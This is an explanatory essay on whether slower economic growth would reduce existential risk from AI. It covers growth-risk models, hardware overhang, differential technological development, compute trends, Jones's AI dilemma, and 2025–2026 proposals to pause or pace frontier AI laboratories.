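- If β is greater than α but γ is 1 or less, people never lose enough of their appetite for consumption, and catastrophe is again certain in the end. When γ is below 1, faster growth can also bring it sooner.
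- If β is greater than α and γ is above 1, survival is possible and faster growth makes it likelier. Many economists' estimates of γ fall in this range. Growth must also stay fast enough: with the example's numbers, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time.

Aschenbrenner had already warned in his original solo draft, *Existential Risk and Growth*, that averting a catastrophe might be impossible if a larger economy adds a lot of risk and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

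All this concerns danger from existing technologies, but inventing new ones can also be dangerous. If each invention carries its own fixed risk, reaching the same inventions sooner does not change the chance of surviving them all, though stopping would. If inventions are more dangerous when many arrive together, inventing faster adds risk unless the planner increases safety enough to compensate. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner weigh the two kinds of danger and conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from that version which adds that the safest rate can be finite, in which case a world already growing faster than that would be safer if it slowed down.

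### What the model leaves out

Issa Rice raised Yudkowsky's argument in November 2019, in the discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's draft. The draft's model does not represent that argument, because it has no race between two research programmes and no results that depend on earlier ones. Its planner buys safety immediately at a known price.

The 2024 paper does contain a warning example close to what Yudkowsky feared, in which development raises the danger but safety improves only with time. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, where x now stands for safeguards that growth cannot speed up, so that x = (1 + t)^(−2) after t years. If technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use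 the example to explain why they assume a planner who adjusts safety to technology, and they say that bad enough policy can reverse their result.

Such a planner would have a good answer to Yudkowsky, though. Bans count as safety spending in the model, so a rich and sensible society could leave a dangerous AI switched off until the slow research was done. Faster growth would then not reduce the time available for that research. The answer depends on whether real governments would do this and could make their rivals do it too.

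Carl Shulman objected in the 2019 discussion that if the world had solved the problems of rivalry and of harms that fall on outsiders, it could have high consumption and very low risk. If it hasn't, he argued, consumption is not the key variable, because the fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. In 2012 he had suggested on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that the cost of containing man-made risks may rise as fast as GDP or faster. A cost that permanently outgrows the economy corresponds to β being no greater than α, the case in which growth cannot save anyone.

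*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later economics paper, reintroduces rivalry by modelling competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it makes the result more dangerous on one side of a cutoff and less dangerous on the other. When builders are racing, the outcome depends not only on wealth but also on market structure and regulation, neither of which a single planner needs.

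### Bringing the end forward

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a more general problem, which is that the value of bringing progress forward depends on whether humanity's end comes sooner too. Suppose this year is worth 1 unit, and the years just before and after the expected end would be worth 10 each. If progress skips ahead by a year and the end date stays the same, humanity gives up a year worth 1 and gains one worth 10. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses the year worth 1 and gains nothing.

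The timing of an asteroid strike doesn't depend on economic growth, and neither, for the most part, does the risk from existing nuclear weapons, which adds up every year. Faster progress can get humanity past such dangers. But growth brings forward the danger from an AI that is fatal when first run, because that AI arrives whenever the technology is ready.

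## Is general growth the right thing to slow?

Faster growth brings dangerous AI closer only if it also speeds up AI research, and it might not. In the comments under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky was much more confident that slower progress in computer hardware would help than that the Great Stagnation was good news. Another commenter asked him to imagine chips that improved by only 4% or 5% a year, about as fast as the economy. Yudkowsky thought such a world would have a much better chance of survival, because its AI builders would need better algorithms to make up for weak hardware, and technology to make humans smarter would be much more likely to arrive before AI. He recalled feeling "really relieved" when he realised that processors had stopped getting faster at running steps one after another.

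That relief was premature, because builders train today's AI systems on chips that do thousands of calculations side by side.

Yudkowsky also said that putting fewer resources into AI specifically would hold back Unfriendly AI without lowering growth, though he warned that some AI research happens inside Google and trading firms, not only in universities. Another commenter, RHollerith, thought a better programming language would be much more dangerous than a random advance of the same economic value, but about half to two-thirds as dangerous as an equally valuable improvement in general-purpose hardware.

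On this view, which industries grow matters more than how fast the whole economy grows. Dr_Manhattan pointed out that Peter Thiel regards computing as the exception to the Great Stagnation. If Thiel is right, a stagnant economy gives little protection against unfriendly AI. John_Maxwell wondered whether better prospects in other industries would draw investors away from software. If they did, faster growth outside computing would delay AI.

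### Choosing what comes first

Instead of changing the speed of everything, people could speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom named "differential technological development" in 2002. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom conjectures that humanity will eventually obtain every important technology within its reach unless research stops altogether. People may still be able to choose the order in which technologies arrive. One reason to develop superintelligent AI before advanced nanotechnology is that the AI could help contain the dangers of nanotechnology, which would do little to contain a superintelligent AI.

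Bostrom thinks that faster hardware probably makes AI harder to control. It brings AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. It also lets builders rely on brute force instead of understanding, for example by simulating evolution until something intelligent emerges. It is hard to give a system made this way precise goals. Faster hardware also makes a fast takeoff more likely, because once the software works, it can immediately spread across a great deal of computing power.

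The danger of spare computing power is also a common objection to slowing AI. Suppose governments ban large training runs for ten years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. When the ban ends, or somebody breaks it, the same budget buys 32 times as much computing power. Researchers call this surplus a hardware overhang. Capabilities that would have arrived in steps, with time to learn from each, could then arrive all at once.

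The objection is strong against a limit on training that leaves chip-making alone, but weak against a limit on chips. It has also weakened somewhat since AI companies became the main buyers of the most advanced chips, because a long ban on training would remove much of the reason to make them. Luke_A_Somers offered a historical version of the objection in the 2013 thread, suggesting that if Charles Babbage had finished his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, research on Friendly AI might have begun much earlier, on weak machines and without a surplus of computing power.

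Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, based a programme on this distinction in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which according to Fortune (2023) responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with the optimists that delaying most technology is very harmful, but treats AI as an exception that calls for unusual care. He calls his position "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. His examples of progress in the follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and prediction markets. All of these add to economic growth without doing much to bring dangerous AI closer.

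According to Bitcoinist, Buterin's programme would also restrict computing power if rules on legal liability proved too weak. The most powerful AI chips would need new signatures every week from several international bodies, which could withhold them to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The overhang objection would apply in full, since the chips would still exist afterwards. But Buterin intends the plan as an emergency measure to gain time, so the surplus would have only a year or two to build up.

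How to pay for the defensive half is less clear. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that Buterin does not specify which market changes would be needed. Companies can sell a more capable model more easily than cleaner air for everybody in a building.

### Growth and computing power since 2013

The years since Yudkowsky's post offer a test of how closely AI follows the economy. The American economy grew roughly 2% to 3% in nearly every year from 2013 to 2025, according to official figures. The exceptions were 2020, when it shrank about 2% because of the pandemic, and 2021, when it grew about 6%. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind leading models had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Growing fourfold a year multiplies computing power by about a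 million in ten years, while growing 3% a year makes an economy about a third larger.

Much of the increase came from companies deciding to spend more. Ben Cottier and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, found that the cost of training a leading model had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Economic growth can't explain that, because the spending took up a rising share of the economy. The best score on an index of AI capability that Epoch AI compiles from many tests also began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, with no comparable change in economic growth.

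If AI budgets follow the economy and it grows at 2% a year for a decade instead of 3%, the budgets end up about 9% smaller. Developers whose computing power quadruples every year make up that difference in less than a month. A slump that frightened investors could do more, but even halving the budgets would delay them by only six months. These estimates leave out any slowing of chip research, which would lengthen the delay. Still, both delays are far shorter than the decades that follow from assuming that AI arrives when the economy reaches a certain size.

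The pandemic slump fits this pattern. In May 2020, during the slump, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with more than a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as the one it had released the year before. One short recession is weak evidence, since OpenAI had planned and paid for the work beforehand, but it does not look like the respite Yudkowsky hoped for. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay records Carl Shulman's earlier view that growth in AI may be only loosely tied to overall growth.

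The effect of AI investment on general growth has become easier to see. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software supplied 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4% of the economy. This overstates the role of AI, because the category includes ordinary computing and because American companies import much of the equipment, which reduces its net contribution to output. Furman also guessed that without the boom, cheaper credit and electricity would have let other industries make up about half the loss. Even so, a policy that cut AI investment sharply in 2025 would have slowed the whole economy, at least for a time.

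### When AI is the source of growth

If AI drives growth, slower growth may be a drawback of safety instead of a means to it. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much danger the extra growth is worth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, since economists value it at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. That multiple rises as people get richer, so at some point they should stop using AI.

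When they should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is only five, already below six, so nobody should switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Nobody knows the real figure, yet doubling it from 1% to 2% changes the answer from 40 years to none.

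His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk taken when society adopts AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Longer lives raise it a great deal. In the last column, AI halves the death rate, so people live an average of 200 years instead of 100, and they weigh the extra years directly against the years they might lose. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, as Jones acknowledges, and would set lower limits on risk.

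Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and AI could make consumption infinite, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI doesn't improve health. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

These are choices between using AI now and never using it. Jones mentions that waiting until safety improves might be better, but he does not model it. We can use his formulas to compare a delay with a risk of extinction. With γ at 2, a ten-year delay at ordinary 2% growth is as bad for society as a 1.6% chance of extinction. If AI would also halve the death rate, the equivalent risk rises to 5.8%. In both cases, the delay would therefore be worthwhile if research during that decade removed a 10% risk, but not if it removed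 a 1% risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, also adds pauses to Jones's model. According to a correction from August 2025, pausing is better than not pausing in some cases.

### Stopping AI and keeping the rest

By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted to stop AI development directly rather than slow the economy. His *Time* essay that March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted to shut down the large computing clusters and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. He pointed out that the field had taken more than 60 years to reach its capabilities at the time, and thought that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. That is 30 years or more, a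 longer delay than any ordinary recession would cause.

The essay treats other technology differently. Yudkowsky said he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology if it never learned to talk or plan, though he would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares proposed barring anyone from having more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also favour research into making humans smarter, so that smarter people can work on the problem. In 2013, Yudkowsky worried that such research would advance together with Unfriendly AI, but under a ban on AI alone it would not.

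The main argument against such a ban is that it may stop much more than AI. If machines come to do most of the world's research, stopping AI would also stop most progress in medicine, energy and other fields, much as a ban on electricity in 1880 would have held back far more than electric lighting. This argument depends on a forecast of AI's share of future growth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* argues that the economic effects will take decades, because companies adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them. If so, a pause in the next few years would sacrifice less growth than in Jones's model, where the boom starts at once.

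The other part of the case is rivalry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. This is a serious objection to one country stopping alone, but Yudkowsky proposes a worldwide ban, and the objection applies to that only if somebody can cheat without being caught. Tomasik had considered a similar worry in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, and guessed that the harm from China gaining on a slower United States would be small compared with the harm from the whole world moving faster.

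### Pacing the leading laboratories

Amodei's essay nevertheless calls for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. He still expects AI to speed up economic growth greatly. His proposal is close to Yudkowsky's old wish for more time, but he would slow only AI and would not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds. He argues that the odds depend on how people build AI, whereas Jones's model takes them as given.

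Slowing AI by steps requires some way to measure it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before its builders train it for particular tasks. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Laboratories would adopt common limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026), noted that a limit on perplexity has an advantage over one on computing power, because better algorithms let a laboratory get more out of the same chips.

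In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI must not be left to improve itself without human oversight. But perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. A laboratory at its perplexity limit could keep making models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool, but says that as a limit it has drawbacks that a complete pacing system would have to make up for.

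Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best of these models. If the same held for the big laboratories, five years of progress would take almost ten with perplexity frozen, a far longer delay than a decade of slightly slower growth would cause. The true delay could be shorter, because laboratories would put more effort into improvements the limit didn't cover.

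OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, presents limits on superintelligence as compatible with building smarter AI for science and business. Its second principle, which Downes (2026) quotes in a piece of the same title, is that progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place." Taken literally, that would halt progress until the safeguards existed, even if that took Yudkowsky's thirty years, but Downes thinks it amounts to having no limits at all.

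Much depends on who judges the demonstration. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already asked whether the industry should police itself, when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would make its own commitment, so a company could give up revenue every month it judged its own safeguards inadequate.
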